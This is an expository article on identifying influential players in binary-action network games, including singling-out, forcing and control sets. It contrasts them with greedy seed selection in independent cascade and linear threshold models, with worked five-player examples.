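# Identifying the Most Influential Players in Network Games, and How This Differs from Choosing Seeds in Cascade Models

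## Network games: players whose choices depend on their neighbours

A network game is a mathematical model of a group in which each member's best choice depends on what its neighbours in a network choose. One example is the US Senate vote of August 2, 2011, which passed the Budget Control Act by 74 to 26 and ended a long dispute over the federal debt ceiling. Support from a senator's own party usually makes a yes vote more attractive, and support from the other party can make it less so. Irfan and Ortiz (2018) discuss this vote in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*. It raises the question of which few senators could, by their own votes, determine how everyone else votes. Irfan and Ortiz regard the bipartisan "gang of six", the senators whose job was to work out a deal, as an intervention of this sort, because such a group would not have formed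 naturally.

Irfan and Ortiz study the outcomes on which the voting over the debt ceiling could settle, without modelling how it got there. They doubt that anyone could reconstruct who persuaded whom, and in what order, despite the intense press coverage, and they doubt even more that anyone could turn such an account into equations. Cascade models, the better-known approach to influence, do follow a behaviour step by step, starting from a set of chosen first adopters.

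### Players, best responses and equilibria

Each game has n players, and each player chooses one of two actions, +1 or −1. Action +1 might mean voting yes, getting a vaccination, installing antivirus software or taking up smoking, and −1 means not doing so. The symbol x_i denotes player i's action. A joint action lists one action for every player. A game with five players has 2^5 = 32 joint actions, and a vote among a hundred senators has more than 10^30.

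Each player has a payoff, a number that ranks outcomes by that player's preferences. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Irfan and Ortiz's general form, player i's payoff is the player's action x_i multiplied by f_i, a number that represents the total influence of the other players on i. The best response is +1 if f_i is positive and −1 if it is negative. If f_i is zero, the player has a tie, and both actions are best responses.

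An equilibrium is a joint action in which every player plays a best response. Its full name is pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where "pure" means that players do not randomise. No player can gain by changing action alone, though two players might gain by changing together. A game can have one equilibrium, many or none.

A tied player meets the equilibrium condition with either action, so a game with many ties can have many equilibria. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues, 2025) calls an equilibrium strict when every player has only one best response there. In its model of play, a tied player may switch actions, so play can leave an equilibrium that is not strict. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) instead assumes that a tied player keeps its current action, so play stays at any equilibrium it reaches. Both conventions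 give the same set of equilibria, but they can lead a group to different outcomes.

### The linear influence game

Irfan and Ortiz give most of their attention to the case in which influences simply add up. In a linear influence game,

f_i = (sum over all j ≠ i of w_ji x_j) − b_i

The number w_ji is the influence factor of player j on player i, and b_i is player i's threshold. Player i's best response is +1 if the sum of the other players' actions, weighted by their influence factors on i, is above b_i, and −1 if it is below. If the two are equal, both actions are best responses. Player j is a neighbour who influences i whenever w_ji is not zero.

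For example, suppose a senator with threshold 1 pays attention to three people: a mentor with influence factor 2, a party colleague with factor 1 and a rival with factor −1. If the mentor votes yes and the other two vote no, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which is above 1, so the senator's best response is yes. If the rival then switches to yes, the sum drops to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the senator's best response becomes no, even though the bill is the same and two of the three now support it.

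A neighbour who abstains from the behaviour also exerts influence, because the second action is −1 and not 0. If that neighbour's influence factor is positive, abstaining lowers the sum. The threshold b_i is therefore not a count of neighbours, but it is easy to convert into one. Suppose a player has d neighbours, all with influence factor 1, and k of them play +1. The sum is k − (d − k) = 2k − d, so +1 is the best response when k is greater than (d + b_i)/2. When b_i is zero, the player follows the majority of their neighbours.

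Influence can run in one direction only, or in both directions with different strengths or opposite signs. A junior senator may want to vote with a party leader who ignores the junior senator. Cao and colleagues call a player stubborn if its threshold is so high or so low that no combination of neighbours could change its best response.

The linear form covers every two-action game in which a player's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from each of the others. Irfan and Ortiz prove that each such game has a linear influence game with exactly the same equilibria. Vanelli and colleagues study the same class, but write the threshold with the opposite sign and call it a bias. The form cannot describe a player who wants to act only when exactly one of two neighbours acts, since no choice of weights and threshold produces that pattern. But it requires only d influence factors and one threshold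 for a player with d neighbours, whereas a table of best responses to every combination of neighbours' actions would have 2^d rows.

### Complements and substitutes

The signs of the influence factors divide these games into types that behave very differently. The standard terms, strategic complements and strategic substitutes, go back to work on oligopoly by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer in 1985. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, defines them for two-action network games using the extra payoff a player gets from the higher action compared with the lower one. A game has strategic complements if this extra payoff never falls when one neighbour switches from the lower action to the higher and everyone else's action stays fixed. It has strategic substitutes if the extra payoff never rises after such a switch. In each case, the condition must hold for every player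 and every neighbour, whatever the other players are doing.

In a linear influence game, player i's extra payoff from choosing +1 over −1 is 2f_i, which changes by 4w_ji when player j switches from −1 to +1. The game therefore has complements if every influence factor w_ji is zero or positive, and substitutes if every one is zero or negative. Many games, such as the Senate with its mix of allies and rivals, fit neither case.

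A messaging app is an example of complements. The more of a person's friends use it, the more reason that person has to install it. Tools that neighbours lend each other are an example of substitutes. A household has little reason to buy a snow blower if a neighbour owns one. The best-shot game, which appears in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games* (2014), is a simple version of this situation. Each player would rather a neighbour act, but will act if no neighbour does. The game also fits the linear form if each player has an influence factor of −1 from each of its d neighbours and a threshold of d − 1. The sum is d when no neighbour acts and d − 2 when one does, so a single active neighbour changes the player's best response from acting to not acting.

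Games of complements always have at least one equilibrium, but games of substitutes may have none. Vanelli and colleagues give an example with three players in a ring, in which player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Whatever the three choose, at least two of them match, and one of those two wants to switch. Games with mixed signs can lack an equilibrium with only two players, if one wants to match and the other wants to differ.

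Whether a game is one of substitutes or complements depends partly on how its actions are labelled. Neary considers bipartite networks, whose players fall into two groups with links only between the groups. Swapping the names of the two actions for everyone in one group turns substitutes into complements and changes only the labels in the equilibria. Neary proves that bipartite networks are exactly the networks on which every two-action game of substitutes has an equilibrium. Vanelli and colleagues apply the same relabelling to two hostile camps. In a Senate where no influence factor within a party is negative and none between parties is positive, renaming yes as no for one party and reversing the sign of its members' thresholds produces a game of complements. Unanimity in this game corresponds to a party-line vote in the original. Real chambers rarely meet these conditions, and a few positive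 influence factors between the parties are enough to make the method fail.

### The five-player majority game

The running example is a game with five players, all linked to one another, in which every influence factor is 1 and every threshold is 0. Each player wants to match the majority of the other four, so the game has strategic complements.

Because the players are interchangeable, whether a set of choices is an equilibrium depends only on k, the number of players at +1. A player at +1 sees k − 1 others at +1 and 5 − k at −1, so its sum is 2k − 6. A player at −1 sees k others at +1 and 4 − k at −1, so its sum is 2k − 4.

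| Players at +1 | Sum for a player at +1 | Sum for a player at −1 | Who wants to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −4 | nobody |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | the player at +1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 (tie) | both players at +1 |
| 3 | 0 (tie) | 2 | both players at −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | the player at −1 |
| 5 | 4 | – | nobody |

For instance, when three players are at +1 and two are at −1, each player at −1 sees three at +1 and one at −1 and wants to switch. Each player at +1 sees two at +1 and two at −1, so has no reason to switch. One player who wants to switch is enough to rule out an equilibrium, and every mixed row of the table has at least one. So only two of the 32 joint actions are equilibria, all +1 and all −1, and both are strict.

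Changing every influence factor from 1 to −1 gives a game of substitutes in which each player wants to be in the minority. Its equilibria are the 20 joint actions with two or three players at +1. None of them is strict, because in each one some players are indifferent between their two actions.

### Submodular functions and the greedy rule

Finding the most influential players means choosing among a very large number of possible groups. A hundred senators, for example, can form about 75 million different groups of five. Work on cascade models handles this problem by using a property called submodularity, which makes a very simple search method reliable.

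Suppose a town has money for two of three possible noticeboards and wants as many of six residents as possible to see a notice. Residents 1, 2, 3 and 4 walk past board A, residents 1, 2 and 5 walk past board B, and residents 3, 4 and 6 walk past board C. Board B reaches three people on its own, but adds only resident 5 once board A is up. The value of a set of boards is a coverage function, which counts the items (here, residents) that at least one chosen element reaches. The items can be weighted if some matter more than others.

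Coverage functions have diminishing returns, and a function with diminishing returns is submodular. In symbols, let f(S) be the value of a set S. The function f is submodular if, whenever S lies inside a larger set T and x is an element outside T,

f(S with x added) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x added) − f(T)

Every coverage function meets this condition, because any resident a new board reaches for the first time when T is in place would also be reached for the first time if only S were in place. Coverage functions are also monotone, which means adding an element never lowers the value.

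The greedy rule builds a set one element at a time, always adding the element that increases the value most. In the example, it first picks board A, which reaches four residents, and then B or C, which adds one more, for a total of five. Boards B and C together would have reached all six, so the greedy rule does not always find the best set. But Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value when the number of picks is fixed and the function is monotone, submodular and zero on the empty set.

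Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) set out the proof in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. Let k be the number of picks, and let the gap be the difference between the best value and the value of the greedy set so far. Adding all the members of the best set at once would close the gap, because f is monotone. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least as much as their joint gain. The best set has at most k members, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy pick is at least as good as that one. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap, which is never more than 1/e. For two picks, the greedy set is guaranteed at least 75% of the best value; in the noticeboard example it did better, with five residents out of six.

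If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can guarantee more in general, even for coverage functions. Feige proved this in 1998, as Filmus, Schwartz and Smal recount in *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (2024). P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

The argument fails if elements are worth more together than apart. If two keys open a safe only when used together, each is worth nothing alone, so the greedy rule gains nothing by picking the first one. The argument also fails without monotonicity. Dutta and colleagues describe a submodular function on one centre and many leaves, in which the centre is worth slightly more than any single leaf, but the leaves add nothing once the centre is chosen. The greedy rule picks the centre and stays at a value just above 1, while the leaves without the centre have a total value equal to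 their number.

### Where the models come from

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which adapted an idea from Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation, is a common source for cascade models and network games. Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the riot ends with a single rioter. Granovetter also let friends count double, an early form of the influence factor. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out, but joins if 15 of the 48 are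 friends and only 5 friends are among the rest, since the weighted share is then 63 out of 120. He thought game theory was poorly suited to large numbers of dissimilar people and to decisions made in sequence. Irfan and Ortiz later used game theory to study dissimilar people without modelling the sequence of their decisions. They asked which joint actions are equilibria, which allowed them to include negative influence. Cascade models do follow the sequence, and usually assume that influence is never negative and that adopters never turn back. In 2001, Domingos and Richardson posed the central computational problem for these models, which is whom to recruit first so that a behaviour spreads as far as possible.

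## How seeds are chosen in cascade models

Seed selection began as a marketing problem. A company that advertises to individual customers would normally contact someone only if the expected profit from that person exceeds the cost of the contact. In 2001, Domingos and Richardson, in *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, added the customer's network value, which is the expected profit from other people whom the customer influences to buy, directly or through others. They estimated network values with data from EachMovie, a film-recommendation site with 2.8 million ratings by 72,916 users. For the film *Space Jam*, a few users had very high network values. A value of 20 means that marketing to one person is like marketing to 20 more for free.

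A company can't find the best set of customers to market to by ranking them and taking the top of the list, because each customer's network value depends on who else is chosen. Trying every combination would take far too long, so Domingos and Richardson used shortcuts, including the greedy rule, which they called hill-climbing. In a test of an advertising campaign, the greedy rule took 14 hours, while a cruder scan through the customers found almost the same profit in 6.7 minutes. They had no proof of how close either method came to the best possible choice. Their model looked for buying probabilities that were consistent with one another rather than following purchases from person to person, so its form is closer to an equilibrium than to a cascade. Richardson and Domingos's *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing* (2002) greatly reduced the computation by using a linear model,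 in which finding the best customers only required solving a system of linear equations.

Most later work uses the version of the problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003), which models the spread step by step. Given a network of n nodes and a number k, the task is to choose a set S of k seeds that maximizes the expected spread σ(S), the average number of nodes, including the seeds, that have adopted by the time the process stops. An expanded journal version with the same title appeared in 2015.

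### Two models of spread

In the independent cascade model, each link from a node v to a node w has a probability p_vw. The seeds adopt at step 0. When a node v adopts, it gets one chance to make each neighbour w that has not yet adopted do so, and it succeeds with probability p_vw, regardless of what happened before. If it succeeds, w adopts in the next step. A node with two adopting neighbours, each with a 1/2 chance of success, therefore adopts with probability 3/4. Adoption is permanent, and the process stops when a step produces no new adopters.

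In the linear threshold model, each node v gives each neighbour w a weight b_vw of zero or more, and v's weights add up to at most 1. Before the process starts, each node draws a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and everything after that is deterministic. At each step, a node adopts if the total weight of its neighbours who have already adopted is at least its threshold.

This model resembles the linear influence game, but it has no negative weights, and a neighbour who has not adopted contributes 0 instead of exerting the opposite influence to one who has. Thresholds are also fixed in the game, whereas Kempe and colleagues make them random to reflect that a marketer does not know them.

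Timing has no effect on the final result in either model. If some nodes in the linear threshold model adopt later than they could, the same nodes will still have adopted by the end, because additional adopters never make a node less likely to adopt. Kempe and colleagues point out that timing does matter in models with competing products, negative opinions or hostile ties. In those models, a node's decision can depend on which neighbour reaches it first.

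### Why the greedy rule works

It is hard to see directly how much one more seed adds to the expected spread, because that depends on a long series of chance events. In their proof, Kempe and colleagues therefore determine the outcomes of all the chance events before the spread begins.

In the independent cascade model, it makes no difference whether chance settles node v's attempt to bring in node w when v adopts or before the process begins. We can therefore treat chance as having settled every link in advance. A link is live if an attempt along it would succeed, and the live links form a live-edge graph. A node adopts exactly when a path of live links leads to it from a seed.

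For any one live-edge graph X, let R(v, X) be the set of nodes that such paths reach from v, including v itself. The seeds in S then produce as many adopters as there are nodes in the union of their sets R(v, X). This is the noticeboard problem again, with seeds as the boards and nodes as the residents, so the number of adopters is a coverage function of S. The expected spread is the average over all live-edge graphs, weighted by their probabilities:

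σ(S) = sum over all X of Prob(X) × (number of nodes in the union of R(v, X) for v in S)

The expected spread is an average of coverage functions, so it is a weighted coverage function. It is therefore monotone and submodular, and it is zero when there are no seeds, so the greedy rule's 1 − 1/e guarantee applies.

For the linear threshold model, Kempe and colleagues use a different draw, choosing at most one incoming link to be live for each node v. They choose the link from w with probability b_vw, and no link with the remaining probability. Fixing all the thresholds in advance would also remove the randomness, but the number of adopters for fixed thresholds is not in general submodular.

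The live-edge version gives the same results as the threshold version. Suppose that neighbours with a total weight of a have adopted but v has not. Then v's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a and 1, so if neighbours with a further weight of c now adopt, v follows with probability c/(1 − a). In the live-edge version, if v's live link does not come from the first group of neighbours, it comes from the second with the same probability, c/(1 − a). The probabilities match at every step, so each possible final set of adopters has the same probability in both versions.

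### An example with five nodes

A network of five nodes, all linked to one another, shows how the gains shrink. Each link has weight 1/4, so each node's incoming weights add up to 1. In the live-edge version, each node picks one of the other four at random. The network is the same as in the five-player majority game, but the thresholds are random.

Suppose there is one seed, and follow the live links backwards from some other node v. The first link comes from the seed with probability 1/4 and from another non-seed with probability 3/4. That second node's link comes from the seed with probability 1/4, from v with probability 1/4, and from a node not yet visited with probability 1/2. A link from v closes a loop with no seed in it, so v never adopts. Continuing in this way until no new nodes are left, the probability that v adopts is

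1/4 + 3/4 × (1/4 + 1/2 × (1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4)) = 71/128

or about 0.55. The expected spread is the seed itself plus four times this probability, which is about 3.22.

With two seeds, each of the three other nodes adopts with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 13/16, which gives an expected spread of about 4.44. With three seeds, each of the two other nodes adopts with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 15/16, which gives an expected spread of about 4.88. With four seeds, the remaining node is certain to adopt.

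| Seeds | Chance that a non-seed adopts | Expected spread | Gain from the last seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71/128 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 13/16 | 4.44 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 15/16 | 4.88 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 5 | – | 5 | 0 |

The first seed produces most of the adoptions. Each later seed adds fewer because it would probably have adopted anyway and has fewer remaining nodes to influence.

### Limits on the guarantee

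Finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard in both models, so no efficient method can always find it if P ≠ NP. For the independent cascade model, this can be shown with the noticeboards. Each board becomes a node, with a link of probability 1 to each resident who walks past it. Each resident is then replaced with many identical copies, so that the boards themselves hardly count towards the total. Choosing seeds in this network amounts to solving the coverage problem, so Feige's limit of 1 − 1/e also applies to the independent cascade model, as Kempe and colleagues show. In 2015 they knew of no comparable limit for the linear threshold model. The limit for independent cascades depends on links that run in one direction. Khanna and Lucier found a method that does strictly better on undirected networks, as Seddighin (2026) recounts in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*.

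The greedy rule also has to compare values of σ(S), and computing even one exactly is intractable on large networks. Kempe and colleagues estimate the values by running the random process many times and averaging the number of adopters. To keep the relative error below ε with high probability, their proof requires a number of runs proportional to n²/ε². Small errors in the estimates only slightly worsen the result, so the guarantee becomes 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε can be made arbitrarily small with more computing time.

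### The 2003 experiments

Kempe and colleagues tested the greedy rule on a network of physicists linked by joint papers. It had 10,748 nodes, one for each researcher, and links between about 53,000 pairs. Two researchers with several joint papers had several parallel links, which strengthened their influence on each other. The experiments compared the greedy rule with picking the nodes with the most links, the nodes with the shortest average distance to all others, or random nodes. They used 1 to 30 seeds and estimated each spread by averaging over 10,000 runs.

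In the linear threshold model, the greedy rule reached about 18% more nodes than choosing seeds by number of links, and over 40% more than choosing them by distance. The best-connected physicists often belonged to the same cluster, so recruiting all of them was wasteful. An independent cascade model in which popular nodes were harder to persuade gave very similar results, though all the values were about 25% lower.

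The results changed when every link had the same probability. At 1% per link, each seed brought in only about three others on average. At 10%, a single well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Seeds chosen by number of links or by distance reached about 2,415 nodes, and adding more then made almost no difference because the first seed would probably have reached them anyway. With more than 12 seeds, even random choice did better than either method. The greedy rule continued to improve the results because it selected seeds to reach parts of the network that earlier seeds had missed.

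These experiments tested the method, not the models. Kempe and colleagues assigned the weights and probabilities by simple rules rather than estimating them from how physicists actually influence each other. They also measured success in the same model that the greedy rule had used to choose its seeds. The network was too large for them to find the best set of seeds, so they could not measure how close the greedy rule came to it.

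### Making the greedy rule fast

Simulating every candidate at every pick is slow. CELF, a method Leskovec and colleagues introduced in 2007, can skip some of these simulations because a node's gain can only shrink as the set of seeds grows. If a node's gain from an earlier round is below the current best candidate's gain, the node doesn't need to be simulated again in that round. This saves a lot of time in practice but does not improve the worst case.

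A larger improvement came from working backwards. Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, pick a node t at random and ask which nodes could have influenced it. Starting from t, their algorithm follows links in reverse, and keeps each one with its probability in the independent cascade model. The nodes it finds form a reverse-reachable set, which contains every node that would have brought in t in that random draw. A set of seeds S reaches t exactly when at least one seed belongs to the reverse-reachable set. Averaging over all choices of t and all random draws gives

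Prob(S meets a random reverse-reachable set) = σ(S)/n

Each reverse search therefore works like a poll of one person. In the five-node example, where the same identity holds, each node appears in about 64% of the reverse-reachable sets, since 3.22/5 is about 0.64. After collecting enough sets, the algorithm applies the greedy rule to choose k nodes so that as many sets as possible contain at least one of them. This is an ordinary coverage problem, and the algorithm uses the same sample for every pick.

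Large reverse-reachable sets take longer to build, but they are common only when the network contains very influential nodes, and then a small sample is enough to estimate those nodes' influence. Borgs and colleagues use this trade-off to bound the total work. Their running time grows in proportion to (m + n) × k × log n / ε², where m is the number of links. Earlier methods with a guarantee of this kind needed time that grew at least as fast as m × n × k, which is far too slow for a network with millions of nodes.

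The conference version of the work claimed a running time without the factor k, a mistake that a later version corrected. The factor arises because the sample must be accurate for all of the roughly n^k possible sets of k seeds at once. Seddighin shows that the algorithm cannot simply drop the factor, because with a sample k times smaller, its result on some networks falls to roughly 1/k^(1/4) of the best value, ignoring logarithmic factors.

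Two papers from September 2026 nevertheless remove the factor k by changing how they sample. Seddighin draws fresh samples in several phases, each time considering only reverse-reachable sets that contain none of the seeds chosen so far. In *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, Zhang (2026) fills a small share of the seed places with random nodes. A reverse search can then stop as soon as it meets one of them, because the final seed set is certain to cover that sample. Zhang developed the proof with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Both methods keep the guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε, and their running time is nearly proportional to the size of the network, however many seeds there are.

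### From local to total diminishing returns

The live-edge proof covers only models that have a live-edge version. Kempe and colleagues also defined a general threshold model, in which each node v has a response function f_v. This function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible set of adopting neighbours, and v adopts once that number reaches its random threshold. The number is the probability that v adopts when exactly those neighbours have adopted. Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if every node's response function has diminishing returns, the total number of adopters does too.

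Mossel and Roch (2009) proved the conjecture in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. If every f_v is monotone and submodular and is zero when no neighbour has adopted, the expected spread is also monotone and submodular. So is the expected value of any other monotone, submodular function of the final set of adopters. The greedy rule therefore keeps its guarantee whenever an additional adopting neighbour raises a node's chance of adopting by no more than it would have if fewer neighbours had already adopted.

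The proof starts from an equivalent way of stating submodularity. For any two sets of seeds A and B,

σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A and B's shared seeds) + σ(all seeds in A or B)

Mossel and Roch run four cascades side by side, starting from seed sets A and B, their intersection, and their union. They need to link the random thresholds in the four cascades so that every node reached from the intersection is always reached from both A and B, and every node reached from the union is always reached from A or from B. Using the same thresholds in all four cascades guarantees the first condition but not the second, because A and B together might push a node over a threshold that neither could reach alone.

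Their solution is to add the seeds in stages, first the shared ones, then those only in A, then those only in B. In the final stage, they flip each threshold within its remaining range, so that a node that would have been hard to persuade becomes easy, and vice versa. This doesn't change any probabilities, because every value in the range is equally likely. The seeds found only in B then face the same flipped thresholds whether or not A's seeds are already in place. By diminishing returns, these seeds add at least as much to a node's response when A's seeds are absent. B's seeds alone therefore also reach any node that the combined process gains in the final stage.

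Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Higher order monotonicity and submodularity of influence in social networks*, studied stricter conditions of the same type, which restrict both how gains shrink and how the shrinking itself changes as more neighbours adopt. They proved that these conditions carry over from single nodes to the total in networks without directed loops. For networks in general, they proved this only when the conditions hold at every order.

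The theorem covers linear threshold models in which a node's weights add up to more than 1. These models have no live-edge version. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (2026) reports seed selection in such a model on the social network Pokec, with 1,632,803 nodes and 30,622,564 links, using one computer with 94 gigabytes of memory. Pokec was the largest network used so far for general threshold models. For large numbers of seeds, the new algorithm was 200 times as fast as an earlier one, and the spread was only slightly smaller.

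### Allowing nodes to turn back

In all these models, adoption is permanent. Kempe and colleagues also describe a non-progressive version, in which nodes can drop the behaviour and adopt it again. Each node draws a new threshold at every step, and its state depends only on which neighbours were adopters in the previous step. An example is a lecturer who decides each semester whether to use a certain textbook. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, and the marketer can make k interventions, each turning a chosen node into an adopter at a chosen step. The objective is to maximise the total number of steps that nodes spend as adopters.

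The version in which nodes can drop what they adopted reduces to the one-way model on a larger network. That network has a separate copy of every node for each step, and each copy responds only to its neighbours' copies from the step before. A lecturer who uses a textbook in spring and drops it in autumn appears as two nodes, one that adopts it and one that doesn't. No copy drops what it has adopted, so the greedy rule's guarantee still holds.

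The reduction works because the thresholds are redrawn at every step, which also changes how much each seed adds. Take the five linked nodes again, with one seed at step 0 and no later interventions. Each adopter adds 1/4 to the chance that each of the other four adopts in the next step, so on average it produces one adopter in that step. The expected number of adopters therefore stays at 1, whereas in the one-way model it rises to 3.22. With k seeds it stays at k, so each additional seed adds the same amount instead of less than the one before.

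With equal weights that add up to 1, this process is the voter model, in which each node copies a random neighbour at every step. Kempe and colleagues note that Even-Dar and Shapira showed that the values of seeds add up in this model, which makes choosing them much easier. If the process runs long enough, either all five nodes adopt or none do, and a single seed leads to full adoption with probability 1/5. These two outcomes match the two equilibria of the five-player majority game. But in the game, where thresholds stay fixed, a single player who starts at +1 and is free to switch always goes back to −1, and no other player switches to +1.

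## What it means for a set of players to be influential in a game

In a cascade model, the expected spread measures the influence of a set of seeds. A network game has no ready-made equivalent. To identify its most influential players, we must first decide which outcome we want, and then what the chosen players have to do for that outcome. These decisions affect the size of the set, even in the five-player majority game.

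### Irfan and Ortiz's definition

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Influence in Networks*, Irfan and Ortiz (2011) proposed an approach based on equilibria alone, and a longer article followed in 2014. The approach starts from a desired equilibrium, such as every senator voting yes. The actions that a set of players take in that equilibrium are the set's prescribed actions. If the game has no other equilibrium in which those players all take their prescribed actions, they form a singling-out set.

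The set of all players always qualifies, which is not much help, so the definition also includes a preference among qualifying sets. Irfan and Ortiz express the two parts with two functions. The goal function g gives each equilibrium x a score g(x, S), and a desired equilibrium x* is one with the highest score. The set preference h gives each set S a score h(S). A most influential set is one that

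maximises h(S), subject to: exactly one equilibrium x has x_S = x*_S

where x_S lists the actions of the players in S. If the goal is one particular equilibrium, g is 1 for that equilibrium and 0 for all others. If the goal is as many adopters as possible, g is the sum of all the players' actions. The usual choice of h favours smaller sets, but h can also give players different weights, for instance because some senators are harder to approach than others.

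Taken literally, the formula fails when several equilibria share the highest score. In the minority version of the five-player game, ten equilibria have three players at +1, and none has more. The formula counts every equilibrium that matches any of the ten, so no set can qualify. Irfan and Ortiz's description in words avoids this problem because it only requires a set to single out one desired equilibrium, which can be any of the ten.

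In the paper's example, six players each want to match the majority of their neighbours, and the target is for everyone to choose +1. Players 1, 2 and 3 are not an influential set, because all three choose +1 in two different equilibria. The pair 1 and 6 is influential, although both players are on the fringes of the network, and so is the pair 3 and 4.

The same results hold in a network of two triangles, one linking players 1, 2 and 3 and the other linking players 4, 5 and 6, joined by a link between players 3 and 4. In every equilibrium, the members of a triangle choose the same action. The two triangles can differ, because players 3 and 4 each have two neighbours in their own triangle and only one in the other, so the game has four equilibria. Knowing the actions of one player from each triangle is enough to determine all six players' actions, whereas knowing those of players 1, 2 and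 3 gives no information about the other triangle.

Players who abstain can be influential in this sense. Suppose that in the target outcome of the five-player minority game, players 1 and 2 adopt (+1) and the other three abstain (−1). Knowing that players 1 and 2 adopt is not enough to identify this outcome, because one of the others could also adopt in equilibrium. The smallest set that identifies it is players 3, 4 and 5. Every equilibrium has at least two adopters, so if those three abstain, players 1 and 2 must both adopt. This cannot happen in seed selection, where a seed is an adopter by definition.

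### Seeing a player's action and holding a player to it

In the five-player majority game, the only equilibria are all +1 and all −1, so any single player is a singling-out set for the target all +1.

Suppose the five players are members of a committee, with +1 as a yes vote. A journalist who knows that the committee is in equilibrium and learns that one member is voting yes can conclude that all five are. Now suppose that all five intend to vote no, and a lobbyist gets one of them to vote yes whatever the others do. Each of the other four sees one yes and three noes and still votes no, so the lobbyist gains only one vote.

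The journalist can rule out a result of one yes and four noes because it is not an equilibrium of the original game: the lone yes voter would rather switch. The lobbyist cannot rule it out, because the captured member no longer follows their own preferences. The singling-out test is about what a player's choice reveals, but an intervention needs a test of what happens when someone holds the chosen players to their actions.

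One such test is whether the set is a forcing set, meaning that when its players are held to their prescribed actions, the other players have only one equilibrium among themselves.

Another test is whether the chosen players can lead everyone else to switch actions through best responses. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2021), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, study two-action games of strategic complements in which everyone playing +1 and everyone playing −1 are both equilibria. They hold the chosen players at +1 and start everyone else at −1. The chosen players form a sufficient control set if some sequence of best responses, with one player switching at a time, brings everyone to +1. A player who is indifferent between the two actions may switch.

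Each test gives a different answer in the five-player majority game. The table shows what happens when some players are fixed at +1 and the free players start at −1.

| Players held at +1 | Sum for each free player | What the free players do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | all stay at −1 |
| 2 | 0 (tie) | may stay at −1 or switch |
| 3 | 2 | both switch to +1 |

With two players held at +1, any of the three free players may switch. Once one does, the other two each see three players at +1 and one at −1, so they want to switch too. Two players are therefore a sufficient control set. They are not a forcing set, because the free players are also in equilibrium if all three stay at −1, and preventing this requires holding a third player. The smallest singling-out set has one player, the smallest forcing set has three, and the smallest sufficient control set has two. In a committee of 101 members who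 all want to match the majority of the others, these sizes would be 1, 51 and 50.

Irfan and Ortiz describe their most influential sets in causal language, writing that the behaviour of such a set "forces" every other individual to a unique choice. This is true of forcing sets, but Irfan and Ortiz's condition does not guarantee it. In the two-triangle network, suppose someone holds players 1 and 6 at +1 while the others are at −1. Players 2 and 5 are tied, and players 3 and 4 each see two neighbours at −1 and one at +1, so all four can stay at −1. Holding a singling-out set in place brings about the target only if we also assume that the group will settle on an equilibrium in which the chosen players would keep their prescribed actions of their own accord.

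### Why ties matter

Whether the lobbyist needs two members or three depends on what tied members do. If a tied member keeps their current action, two captured votes change nothing, and the lobbyist needs a third.

Como and colleagues also consider random play, in which a randomly picked free player updates their action at each step, and a tied player is equally likely to choose either action. With two players held in the five-player game, one of the free players eventually switches to +1. That player is still tied and may switch back, but once a second free player joins, both prefer to stay at +1. Everyone reaches +1 after seven updates on average. Como and colleagues prove that under random play a sufficient control set brings everyone to +1 with probability one if all +1 is a strict equilibrium, as it is here.

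A small change in the thresholds removes the difference between the two tests. If every threshold were −0.5 instead of 0, two held players would give each free player a strict preference for +1, so both tests would require two players. With thresholds of 0.5, both would require three. Exact ties are unlikely when the weights and thresholds are estimated from data, but a small estimation error can then change whether two players are enough.

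### How the three tests are related

If the target is an equilibrium of the original game, every forcing set is also a singling-out set, whatever the signs of the influence factors. In any equilibrium of the original game where the chosen players take their prescribed actions, the other players are all playing best responses, so they would also be in equilibrium among themselves if the chosen players' actions were fixed. With a forcing set, the only such equilibrium is the one in which they play their target actions, so no other equilibrium of the original game can share the prescribed actions.

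The reverse does not follow, as the committee example shows. In the original game the chosen players must also play best responses, which rules out some outcomes that are possible when someone fixes their actions.

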